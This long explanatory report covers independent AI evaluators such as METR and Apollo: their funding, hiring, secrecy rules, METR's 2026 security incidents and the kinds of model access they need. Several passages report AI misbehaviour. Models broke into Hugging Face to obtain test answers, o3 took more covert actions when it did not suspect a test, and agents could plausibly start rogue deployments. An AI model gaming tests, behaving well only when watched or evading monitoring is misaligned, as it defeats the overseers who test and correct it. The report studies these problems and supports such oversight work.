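Suppose an evaluator has $3 million, no new income for the moment, and ten staff who each cost $200,000 a year, including their computing. It spends about $167,000 a month, so it has 18 months of runway. It wants to keep at least six months' spending in reserve, as Apollo does, and a hiring round takes three months. The evaluator spends $500,000 on its existing staff during the round, so it has $2.5 million left when the recruits start.

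| New staff | Monthly spending after they start | Runway on the day they start | Six-month reserve | Time until only the reserve is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $167,000 | 15 months | $1 million | 9 months |
| 5 | $250,000 | 10 months | $1.5 million | 4 months |
| 10 | $333,000 | 7.5 months | $2 million | 1.5 months |

Hiring raises both an evaluator's monthly spending and the reserve it needs, so the time it has to raise money falls faster than its runway. Doubling its staff would halve its runway, from 15 months to 7.5, but cut the time before it reaches its reserve by five-sixths. To keep a 15-month runway, it would have to raise another $1.25 million before five recruits started, or $2.5 million before ten did.

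Raising money also takes time. If a grant takes six months to obtain, an evaluator that hires five people must start fundraising two months before they join, while it is still interviewing. One that hires ten must start four and a half months before they join, which is before the hiring round opens. The leaders then have to raise money while choosing and preparing for recruits.

Apollo argued in 2023 that it could always postpone its next hiring round. That would avoid further costs, but it would still have to pay the people it had already hired. Being able to postpone is more useful when an evaluator hires in smaller groups. If the evaluator in the example hires five people and immediately begins looking for five more, it will have $1.75 million when the second group starts, less than the $2 million reserve it would need for 20 people. It can foresee this shortfall and cancel the second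 round unless it raises at least $250,000.

Some costs rise in large steps as an evaluator hires. It may need to rent a bigger office or buy a security system before the new staff arrive. These fixed costs further shorten the time its funding will last, and a lease is hard to cancel if a grant falls through.

### Signs that growth has outrun capacity

An evaluator may have hired faster than it can cope if:

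- senior researchers spend so much time on interviews, training and supervision that their own projects stop;
- finished results wait longer for review, or fewer people read them before publication;
- each group of recruits takes longer to become useful than the one before;
- people often have to wait for one another or have no clear task;
- recruits leave within their first year, or experienced colleagues leave soon after a large hiring round;
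- the money will fall to the minimum reserve before new income can arrive; or
- staff make more mistakes with confidential information, relative to their number.

Any of these signs can have other causes. Redwood lost people partly because its research disappointed them, and a rise in reported mistakes may only mean that staff have become more willing to admit them. Growth is a more likely explanation when several signs appear soon after the same hiring round. To notice this, an evaluator needs records from before it grew, such as how long reviews took.

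### Keeping secrets as the staff grows

Evaluators also have to keep developers' secrets, and each newcomer may be one more person who knows about an unreleased model. If each person with access had a 1% chance of a serious slip in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 5% with five people and 14% with 15. Nobody knows the real figures, but newcomers are probably more likely to slip than experienced colleagues.

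METR tries to limit how many of its staff know each secret. Its six confidentiality levels range from public information to information that it "silos", or restricts to certain staff. The levels also apply to its funding, its policy work and its relationships with developers. Staff mark documents and Slack channels with the relevant level so that nobody has to remember it.

Only the researchers directly involved may know information at the most restricted level, which covers an unreleased model's abilities, the dates of its evaluation and the name of its developer. They use the model's codename to refer to its developer, as in "playful-panda lab". For each evaluation, they make a secret copy of METR's testing code and analysis software that only they can open. METR's platform also stops researchers from viewing transcripts from models they don't have permission to see.

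Newcomers have to learn some unexpected ways they can give information away. A meeting's name may appear on a display outside the room. Confirming that METR lacks access to one model may help a listener guess which models it does have. A forecast on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Staff are allowed to say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks, but they should not casually say that no company is close to a certain ability. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and discusses what went wrong.

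Apollo set out rules for access to sensitive information in July 2023, two months after its founding (Apollo Research, 2023). It planned to build internal software that would show a researcher "model 1" instead of the developer's name. Projects could be Public, Private (open to all employees) or Secret (open only to selected people), and each one began as Secret. By default, the director chose the level after consulting the people who had proposed the project. This was manageable with a handful of projects, but the director would have more of these decisions to make as the organisation grew.

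Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), new projects still start at the highest security level. Apollo also grants access by role and, at the time, was working towards certification under two widely used security standards. These measures let Apollo hire people without telling them everything.

Silos also make internal review harder. METR shares its methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff, so colleagues outside an evaluation can criticise the design of a test. But they cannot read what the model wrote, which is where a mistake about whether it cheated would be visible. In a 15-person evaluator with four people on a secret model, the best judge of such cases may be among the other eleven. The evaluator can give that person access as a reviewer, but then one more person knows the secret. METR has not reported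 that silos weakened its reviews, though its rules make the difficulty likely.

Silos probably slow down training too, since newcomers need permission to study the transcripts of earlier secret evaluations. A larger evaluator can more easily spare an experienced reviewer who took no part in the original work, but only once enough of its recruits have become experienced.

### METR's two security incidents in 2026

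The first incident began in March. According to METR (2026), a researcher without access to sensitive information was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had deliberately put the server on the public internet, behind a Google login. But the application, which the researcher had built largely with AI, contained a flaw that silently turned the login off, so anyone could use the application for several days.

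An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the code that let it use a developer's models. The key worked only for publicly available models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that METR did not lose this amount directly, because the developer had supplied the credits free.

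METR was slow to notice for several reasons. Its staff were used to evaluations that consumed huge amounts of computing and produced odd error messages. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer had refused for exceeding its limits. The credits were free, so no bill drew attention, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Afterwards, METR tightened its rules on keeping its keys and data on outside machines and began reviewing any application that a researcher wanted to make public.

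In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

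Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer let outsiders query a database and reach unpublished results. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but staff had included some sensitive data by mistake. METR took the service down when the attack began, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any private data.

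METR was hiring during these months, but it does not name hiring as a cause of either incident. It cites software flaws, weak monitoring and misplaced data. Its access restrictions limited the damage in March, because the researcher whose server was attacked had no sensitive keys. They were less effective in May, because sensitive data was in a database meant for something else.

METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. A small evaluator with access to unreleased models needs much of the same security expertise as a large one, but has a smaller staff and budget over which to spread the cost. For the ten-person evaluator with $3 million, two security posts at $200,000 a year each would cut the runway from 18 months to 15 before it hired any more researchers.

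## Why can evaluators not find enough people?

METR can now afford more staff than it can find. Few people have the skills it needs, and AI developers, which can offer shares as well as a salary, want to hire many of them. Hiring became METR's main difficulty only recently. In 2024 it had more trouble getting access to models than finding people to test them.

### From a shortage of access to a shortage of people

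In a 2024 online discussion, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, accepted that METR was short of capacity but thought developers' reluctance to share access and information held the work back more. METR could not promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, she agreed, but she rejected the idea that Anthropic was eager for outside testing and could find nobody to do it usefully. METR could help in some ways that needed little labour, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or sending an employee to observe how a developer worked.

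By August 2026, Barnes was saying that METR could raise the money it needed but could not find the staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Ideally, she said, METR would be many times larger. It had 35 people and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Governments, companies and religious groups were asking it for help. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

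Barnes had some reason to stress the shortage, since the interview would also reach possible recruits. But an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to tell donors that money is not the problem, and METR's finances support her claim. The $71 million in commitments it reported that month would pay 35 people $500,000 a year each for about four years, not counting benefits and computing.

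Developers had meanwhile given METR much more to do. Between 22 September and 5 November 2026, METR published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report, testimony to the US Senate and the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. News also came in October that six METR staff would get employee-like access at a developer. In 2024, Barnes had listed an embedded employee among the less demanding kinds of work, but six people are about a sixth of METR's staff.

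The shortage extends beyond METR. In *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, Irwin (2026) reported that too few people were qualified to do the regular outside audits that some lawmakers want. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people could answer the technical questions or related questions about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but not insurmountable.

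Irwin also quoted two supporters of such laws, Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode and Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress. Snyder praised a Massachusetts bill that would require a risk evaluation roughly every four months. Jacobs said the bill she was drafting would have the government do some of the work until there were enough auditors. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, wrote that Illinois has already ordered audits by a profession that does not yet exist.

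Not every evaluator has always struggled to hire. Apollo's first-choice candidates accepted all five of its offers in the second half of 2024. An evaluator can fill five positions through luck, but it can't rely on luck to multiply its staff.

### Which skills are scarce

An evaluator needs engineers who can build tests for AI agents. Each test needs a computer environment for the agent to work in, clear instructions, and a scoring method that the agent can't easily cheat, so a good idea is only a small part of the job. In December 2023 METR offered outsiders a bounty for ideas for such tests, detailed specifications, or finished and tested versions.

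The rest of the work needs versatile software engineers, who can also work for almost any technology company. In an advertisement for an *engineering lead*, from 2024 or earlier, METR suggested that a former founder or an engineering manager might fit. It asked for sound technical design and clear, correct code, and treated machine learning experience as a bonus.

Tests become too easy as models improve, so evaluators must keep building harder ones. According to 金融界, the length of task that models can complete has doubled every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. At those rates, tasks must become between three and eight times longer each year to stay equally hard. If METR timed people on every task, the amount it would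 have to pay them would rise at the same rate. METR's latest set includes tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

Judging ambiguous results is a rarer skill. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, and no formula could determine which figure to believe. Someone had to know from experience what cheating looks like, when a flawed test has caused a failure, and when to discard a measurement. People learn this mainly by reading many transcripts from capable agents, and few organisations outside the developers and evaluators have had reason to do that.

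Evaluators also have to question a developer's engineers. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents was as useless as giving them none. He said auditors mainly need access to people. Evaluators also need to know what to ask those people. If a developer says that its training put no pressure on a model to disguise its reasoning, an evaluator who has trained large models can ask which parts of the process might have done so by accident, while one without that experience may simply record the answer.

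Chiodo argues that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because auditors cannot audit a role missing from their own team. By that standard, no evaluator of 35 people could audit a whole developer. METR focuses on a narrower question, loss of control, so it can do without many of these roles, but the range of skills it needs has grown. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test. METR helped to investigate, and soon afterwards it advertised for a specialist in cyberforensics, which involves reconstructing an intruder's actions from digital records.

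### Why developers can outbid evaluators

Evaluators have narrowed the salary gap that led Apollo to lose candidates and staff in its first year. METR's base salaries are now "competitive with top AI labs", according to its *Careers* page, and its benefits include 21 weeks of parental leave and a budget for management coaching. The engineering lead was to earn about $250,000 to $400,000. The cyberforensics post is a different job, but its range started above that, at $402,048, and went up to $578,583, according to Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, a scornful commentary on the advertisement.

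METR cannot offer its employees shares. Suppose METR and a developer each offer a researcher $500,000 a year, and the developer adds shares worth $1 million over four years. METR would have to pay $750,000 a year to match the offer, or $1 million a year if the shares doubled in value. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its offers harder to compete with, because employees can usually sell shares more easily once a company is listed. The listing could eventually help evaluators too, if some of those employees become rich enough to stop caring about pay.

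METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that more employees of AI companies might join METR, even without equity, if there were a clear system of regulation. He expected that the field could grow very quickly once the industry or the government set firm rules. If he is right, some candidates hesitate because an evaluator's role is uncertain. A developer can decide whether to let METR evaluate its models, whereas its own safety staff can at least count on working with them.

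Selection also takes time. METR may ask candidates for a coding screen, a take-home test, technical and behavioural interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. It pays candidates for the tests and the trial, which makes the process fairer to people who can't afford unpaid work. A long process gives AI developers time to make their own offers. METR could shorten it, but would then know less about the people it hires, and their mistakes can change a published finding.

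### Do evaluators take people from other safety work?

Anyone who joins an evaluator might have been more useful in another job. In 2023 Hubinger wondered whether Apollo's researchers would do more good inside a developer, but this became much less of a concern once Apollo got access to the newest models. A developer's safety researchers can still change how the company trains a model, which outsiders rarely can, but an evaluator's researchers can publish findings that the company would not choose to publish. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, founded METR because she thought the industry needed an independent organisation to judge it.

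Others have accused METR of using up the field's experienced people. In a later online discussion, Barnes replied that only two or three of METR's current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before they joined. She said she tracked this when hiring because she did not want to pull people away from other good work. A critic then named 14 people on the staff list, including Barnes, who had been part of the AI safety community for years and would probably be working on related projects if METR did not exist.

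Barnes went through the critic's examples almost one by one. She said METR had hired one person straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate. Several had worked in grantmaking or policy, and two of the more experienced had joined only recently. She conceded that she had overstated her first claim, and named a colleague she considered a clearer example than any of the critic's. But she maintained that METR had done little to reduce the supply of technical safety researchers, and for contrast she listed 30 people at Anthropic who had done such research elsewhere, including Hubinger.

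Much of this dispute was about whom to count. Barnes meant technical researchers, while her critics also counted organisers, grantmakers and good communicators, and one critic considered such people more valuable. On that broader count, this critic ranked METR and Apollo just behind the developers among the places people had gone to work. Barnes doubted that ranking because the UK's AISI is much larger than either.

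Neither side could establish what the recruits would otherwise have done. Their previous jobs are a poor guide, because a new graduate might have gone to a developer's safety team and an experienced researcher might have been about to leave the field. On numbers alone, Barnes has the better case, because even if all 25 of METR's technical staff had come from other safety work, they would still be fewer than the people she named at Anthropic. Whether Anthropic's recruits are a loss depends on how useful safety work inside a developer is, which was Hubinger's original question.

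Researchers also leave evaluators for developers, and these moves affect evaluators more. Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked at Apollo, later joined Google DeepMind, which could have managed without him. At an evaluator with 15 people, losing one experienced researcher may end a project.

### Inside knowledge and loyalty

Some recruits come from the developers that evaluators test. Joe Benton, for example, moved from Anthropic to METR. Such recruits can save an evaluator months because they know which internal tests and records exist, who is likely to have the answer to a question, and when an official description leaves something out. Knowledge of Anthropic is especially useful to METR, which published five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

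But a recruit from an AI company may still have friends there, own its shares or hope to return. METR acknowledged that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). It also disclosed that it worked from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

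The standards evaluators set for themselves are looser. METR helped write AEF-1, the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works for the company he is assessing. During the assessment, she offers him a job there at four times his salary, and he writes a favourable report.

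A pending job offer from a developer is probably a more serious problem than a past job there. A past job is usually public, so readers can allow for it, but outsiders may not know that an evaluator is discussing a job with a developer. The field has so few employers that many evaluators will at some point consider one. An evaluation organisation could require its staff to report such talks and take them off any work on that developer.

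Former employees are harder to exclude because there are so few other people to hire. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a "revolving door" between evaluators, developers and charitable funders. One example is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a philanthropic funder and now runs Guidelight, another organisation in this circle. If evaluators refused everyone with such a history, they would lose many of the people best able to question a developer, including METR's founder.

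METR says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments of companies. It could also have former Anthropic employees assess OpenAI for their first year or two, and former OpenAI employees assess Anthropic. They would bring their general knowledge of how developers work without judging their old colleagues, though OpenAI might object to being questioned by someone who had recently worked for a rival. With 35 people, METR has limited ability to assign staff this way.

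### Remedies

Higher pay has helped METR compete for staff, but it does not increase the number of experienced people and may only move them from one evaluator to another. A smaller organisation with Apollo's 2023 budget per researcher would now struggle to keep anyone METR wanted to hire.

Training produces new evaluators slowly. In late 2025 the training programme MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the field was short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Employers therefore hired very selectively, and promising candidates could not enter the field. This explains why METR can urgently need staff while capable people look for work. The shortage also means that training programmes compete with evaluators for the same experts. If ten senior researchers each brought one newcomer up to their own level in two years, the field would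 have 20 senior researchers, but models' time horizons would have doubled at least three times.

Contractors are quicker to find. They can build tests and time themselves on tasks before a secret model arrives, but confidentiality makes them less useful after that.

Secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation, use scarce people efficiently. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. A developer could also lend engineers to an evaluator, but the engineers would expect to go back, so their loyalty would be more doubtful than if they had left the developer for good.

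The remaining hope is that AI will do more of the work. METR tested this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) by having models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

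Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and what a result would show, and a computer cannot check those decisions. In a separate 2026 experiment, researchers gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided but made little progress on the questions.

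AI can therefore probably relieve the shortage of test builders before it relieves the shortage of people who decide what to build. That would make senior staff relatively scarcer, and it could remove some of the junior jobs in which people now learn. MATS's interviews are consistent with this, since automation was raising the standard newcomers had to meet.

AI already does much of the reading. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments, more than a few people could have read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 in credits on having AI analyse them. But METR acknowledged that the AI agents were often unreliable. One of the models it used had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that this model had deceived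 it. The investigation therefore still depended on people who could tell when to distrust the analysis.

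## What kinds of access are there, and which tests need which?

Even skilled staff can study only what a developer lets them see. This may be just the public product, or may include unreleased models, confidential documents and conversations with the developer's engineers. Deeper access lets an evaluator answer more questions but exposes more of the developer's secrets.

### The ladder of access

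The kinds of access run roughly from least to most extensive, but a developer can grant a higher level without the lower ones. For example, it can show an evaluator internal documents without providing a model.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. It shows how the product behaves, but safeguards may make the model refuse tasks it is able to do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on the number of requests may also leave the evaluator with too few results to draw a conclusion. Evaluators who rely on this interface can find a danger only after the model has been released to the public.

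Access to an unreleased checkpoint lets an evaluator start work before the model is released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates. An evaluator can use an early checkpoint to find faults in its tests before running them on the final one.

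The raw chain of thought helps explain a result. If a model fails a task, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the ability, declined to help or failed on purpose, which is often unclear from the answer alone.

Evaluators may also get a version of a model without some of the usual safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers that filter out harmful questions and answers. A "helpful-only" model answers any request. OpenAI let outside testers in cybersecurity and biosecurity try models both with and without safeguards. Testing the unprotected version shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and comparing the two versions shows how much protection the safeguards give.

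Fine-tuning access lets evaluators train the model further on their own examples. Safety training may hide an ability without removing it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

At higher levels of access, the evaluator can look inside the model. A modest form of this access reveals log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An evaluator that sees only the answers needs about 2,100 attempts to measure this rate with a standard error of one percentage point, but one that sees the probabilities can read the rate from a single attempt. The reduction in attempts is smaller for long computer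 tasks, where success depends on thousands of successive choices.

Full white-box access includes a model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns input into output. Gradients show how a small change in the weights or the input would affect a chosen result. Researchers draw the boundaries between kinds of access differently. Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning in a middle category, "grey-box" access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as a white-box technique. An evaluator's report is therefore clearer if it lists exactly what the developer provided.

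Internal documents and interviews cover what testing the model can't show, such as how the developer trained it and what the developer's own tests found. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR then said that outside investigators of such an incident should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use an AI classifier to search the training data for similar behaviour. Removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changed would also help.

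At the highest level of access, an evaluator's staff work inside the company, where they can follow up an answer by checking another system or asking another engineer.

One evaluation can combine several levels of access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. But METR could not establish whether OpenAI's training was removing bad behaviour or teaching models to evade the company's monitoring. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could never settle this, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

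### Time, computing and other conditions

An evaluator also needs time to use its access. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply.

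Some tests also need a lot of computing power. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous it could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. Few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure and expertise for such large experiments. OpenAI therefore ran them itself and asked outsiders, including METR, to review its methods and results over several weeks. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, but they depended on OpenAI's experiments.

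The evaluator must also know which version it has tested, because a developer could provide one version for testing and sell another. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. At first, outsiders would have to trust the developer to label its models honestly, though cryptography might later be used to prove that the labels are accurate.

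Technical support from the developer can make a test more effective. After METR's early work on one of Anthropic's models, the company's researchers said they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. But the more a developer helps design a test, the less independent the test becomes. Permission to publish matters too, since the public can't learn from findings that the developer keeps confidential.

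More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only one week has little use for hundreds of pages of internal documents. Even a complete description of the training data may not help it find a backdoor, a hidden flaw that only a particular input triggers.

### Matching access to the question

| Question | Access usually needed | What weaker access may miss |
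|---|---|---|
| What can a released product do? | The public interface | |
| Can an unreleased model complete long software tasks? | A near-final checkpoint and a large computing allowance | Risks from the model's use before release |
| How much could a model help an attacker who got past its safeguards? | A version without safeguards, and ideally fine-tuning | Abilities that refusals hide |
| Does a model hide its aims or fail on purpose? | The raw chain of thought, and activations if the model may not write down what it suspects | Good behaviour that occurs only in tests |
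| Why did a model misbehave in a real incident? | The models involved, full transcripts, staff interviews and training data | Causes that lie in the training |
| Could AI agents escape control inside a company? | The best internal models, internal documents, interviews and tests of the monitoring | What the company lets its agents do, and how closely it watches them |

METR addressed a question of the last kind in its work with four developers in early 2026. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. METR could not have reached these conclusions by testing public products, because they depended partly on the companies' security and monitoring.

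With internal documents, an evaluator can also find that a developer's argument is weaker than it looks. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, so METR could see what the public version would leave out (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which drew on non-public material, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

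Charnock and colleagues propose three standard packages. The first gives evaluators black-box access, including the chain of thought and a helpful-only model, along with basic information and at least 20 business days. The second adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's own tests. The third adds full white-box access, complete internal reports and more time. The one-week evaluations of Claude fell short of even the first package. Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already offer the second. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

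### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues, three of whom worked at Apollo, argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so an evaluator has to guess which ones matter. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an evaluator that samples 1,000 conversations at random has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. An evaluator with only black-box access also can't easily tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it.

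White-box access gives evaluators better ways to search for flaws. With gradients, a program can calculate which changes to an input will bring the model closer to failure, instead of trying changes blindly. Evaluators can also alter the model's activations directly, which may expose a flaw even if nobody has found an input that triggers it.

Looking inside a model can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of the model treating conservatives and liberals alike. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence, though not conclusive, because the classifier might be too weak to detect the difference.

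Casper and colleagues admit that white-box tools are imperfect. Gradient methods work best on images, because a program can make small changes to a pixel but not to a word. Some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and nobody has yet found a way to analyse a large model's workings thoroughly. Their paper makes a strong case that evaluators could learn more from white-box access, but a weaker case that existing tools would reliably find what black-box tests miss.

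*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of black-box access. The same methods work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks, and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since they also want auditors to query the model.

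*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what access researchers used and wanted by reviewing 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. Of the 15 papers on evaluation, five relied solely on an application programming interface (API), which lets a program query a model automatically. None of the 25 interpretability papers did. Fourteen of the interpretability papers studied models that the researchers' own organisations had built, and most of the rest used open models.

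Seven interviewees, all mainly based at universities, said access helped determine which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager mention a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback and learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way.

The interviewees thought that querying a model was enough for many evaluations at the time, but might not be enough for later models. They hoped interpretability would eventually help, though one was "fairly confident" that no existing approach could support confident claims about safety. This is weak evidence that evaluators can do without white-box access, since the review counted what researchers used, and evaluators may have used only black-box tests because developers offered no other access.

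### Apollo's argument from evaluation awareness

By 2026 models often recognised when they were being tested, which gave evaluators a new reason to want deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness affects every black-box result. A deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until its release.

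Apollo's most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. The model took covert actions more often when it was not reasoning about being tested. Removing such reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic studied its Claude Mythos Preview model using probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. It found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, whereas the model mentioned being tested in 0.8%. Using a later technique that translates activations into words, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time, even though the model had never mentioned a test.

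Apollo wants evaluators to receive, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning access and models with reduced safeguards. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", which would let an evaluator suppress the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness so that the model treats a test as real. Anthropic has done this in its own tests and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. More generally, Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

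The o3 experiment is good evidence that suspicion of a test can change a model's behaviour. But it required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which a developer could provide without sharing activations or weights. The case for sharing activations depends more on Anthropic's probes, which might be detecting something that often accompanies evaluation awareness rather than the awareness itself. Outsiders would need similar access to activations to check this.

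Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but it would also need people who could use that access, since it appears to have wound down its interpretability team.

### Why developers refuse

Developers worry most about the theft of a model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief with the weights would have the finished model. Even if a developer withholds the weights, someone with enough access to the model's activations may be able to reconstruct the weights. Even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design.

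Other trade secrets are easier to carry away. By one estimate, better model designs and training methods halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a few technical details could save a competitor a lot of money. An evaluator that works with several developers might accidentally pass these details on. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be a bigger risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. Training data also raises legal problems, because it may contain private information or copyrighted work.

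Some kinds of access could also be misused. A helpful-only model would assist with a cyberattack, and a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone evade it. The METR key that was stolen in 2026 worked only for public models, but the theft shows why a developer might hesitate to give a small organisation anything more sensitive.

Finally, access takes up the developer's staff time. Engineers have to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often just before a release, which a long evaluation may delay. Charnock and colleagues think that a dedicated contact person and standard terms would reduce this burden, and that the security risks are manageable.

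Some reasons for refusing have little to do with security. An evaluator with deeper access is more likely to find something embarrassing, and a developer that does not reveal which version it provided can more easily present a favourable result. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a refusal is meant to protect a developer's secrets or its reputation.

### Ways to share access safely

Structured access is any arrangement that lets outsiders study a model under controls. Bucknall and Trager propose an API for researchers that would offer log-probabilities, fine-tuning, more information about the model and continued access to older versions. More trusted researchers would get more access. They left out activations and weights because these were so sensitive and the methods for studying them so immature.

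Casper and colleagues would go further and give evaluators "de facto white-box access". The evaluator's program would run on the developer's computers, where it could analyse the model's inner workings and return results, but the evaluator couldn't copy the weights. In a related scheme, the evaluator develops its program on a mock model before submitting it to run on the real one. Designers of such systems still have to decide which results are safe to return, since enough information about activations could let someone rebuild part of the model.

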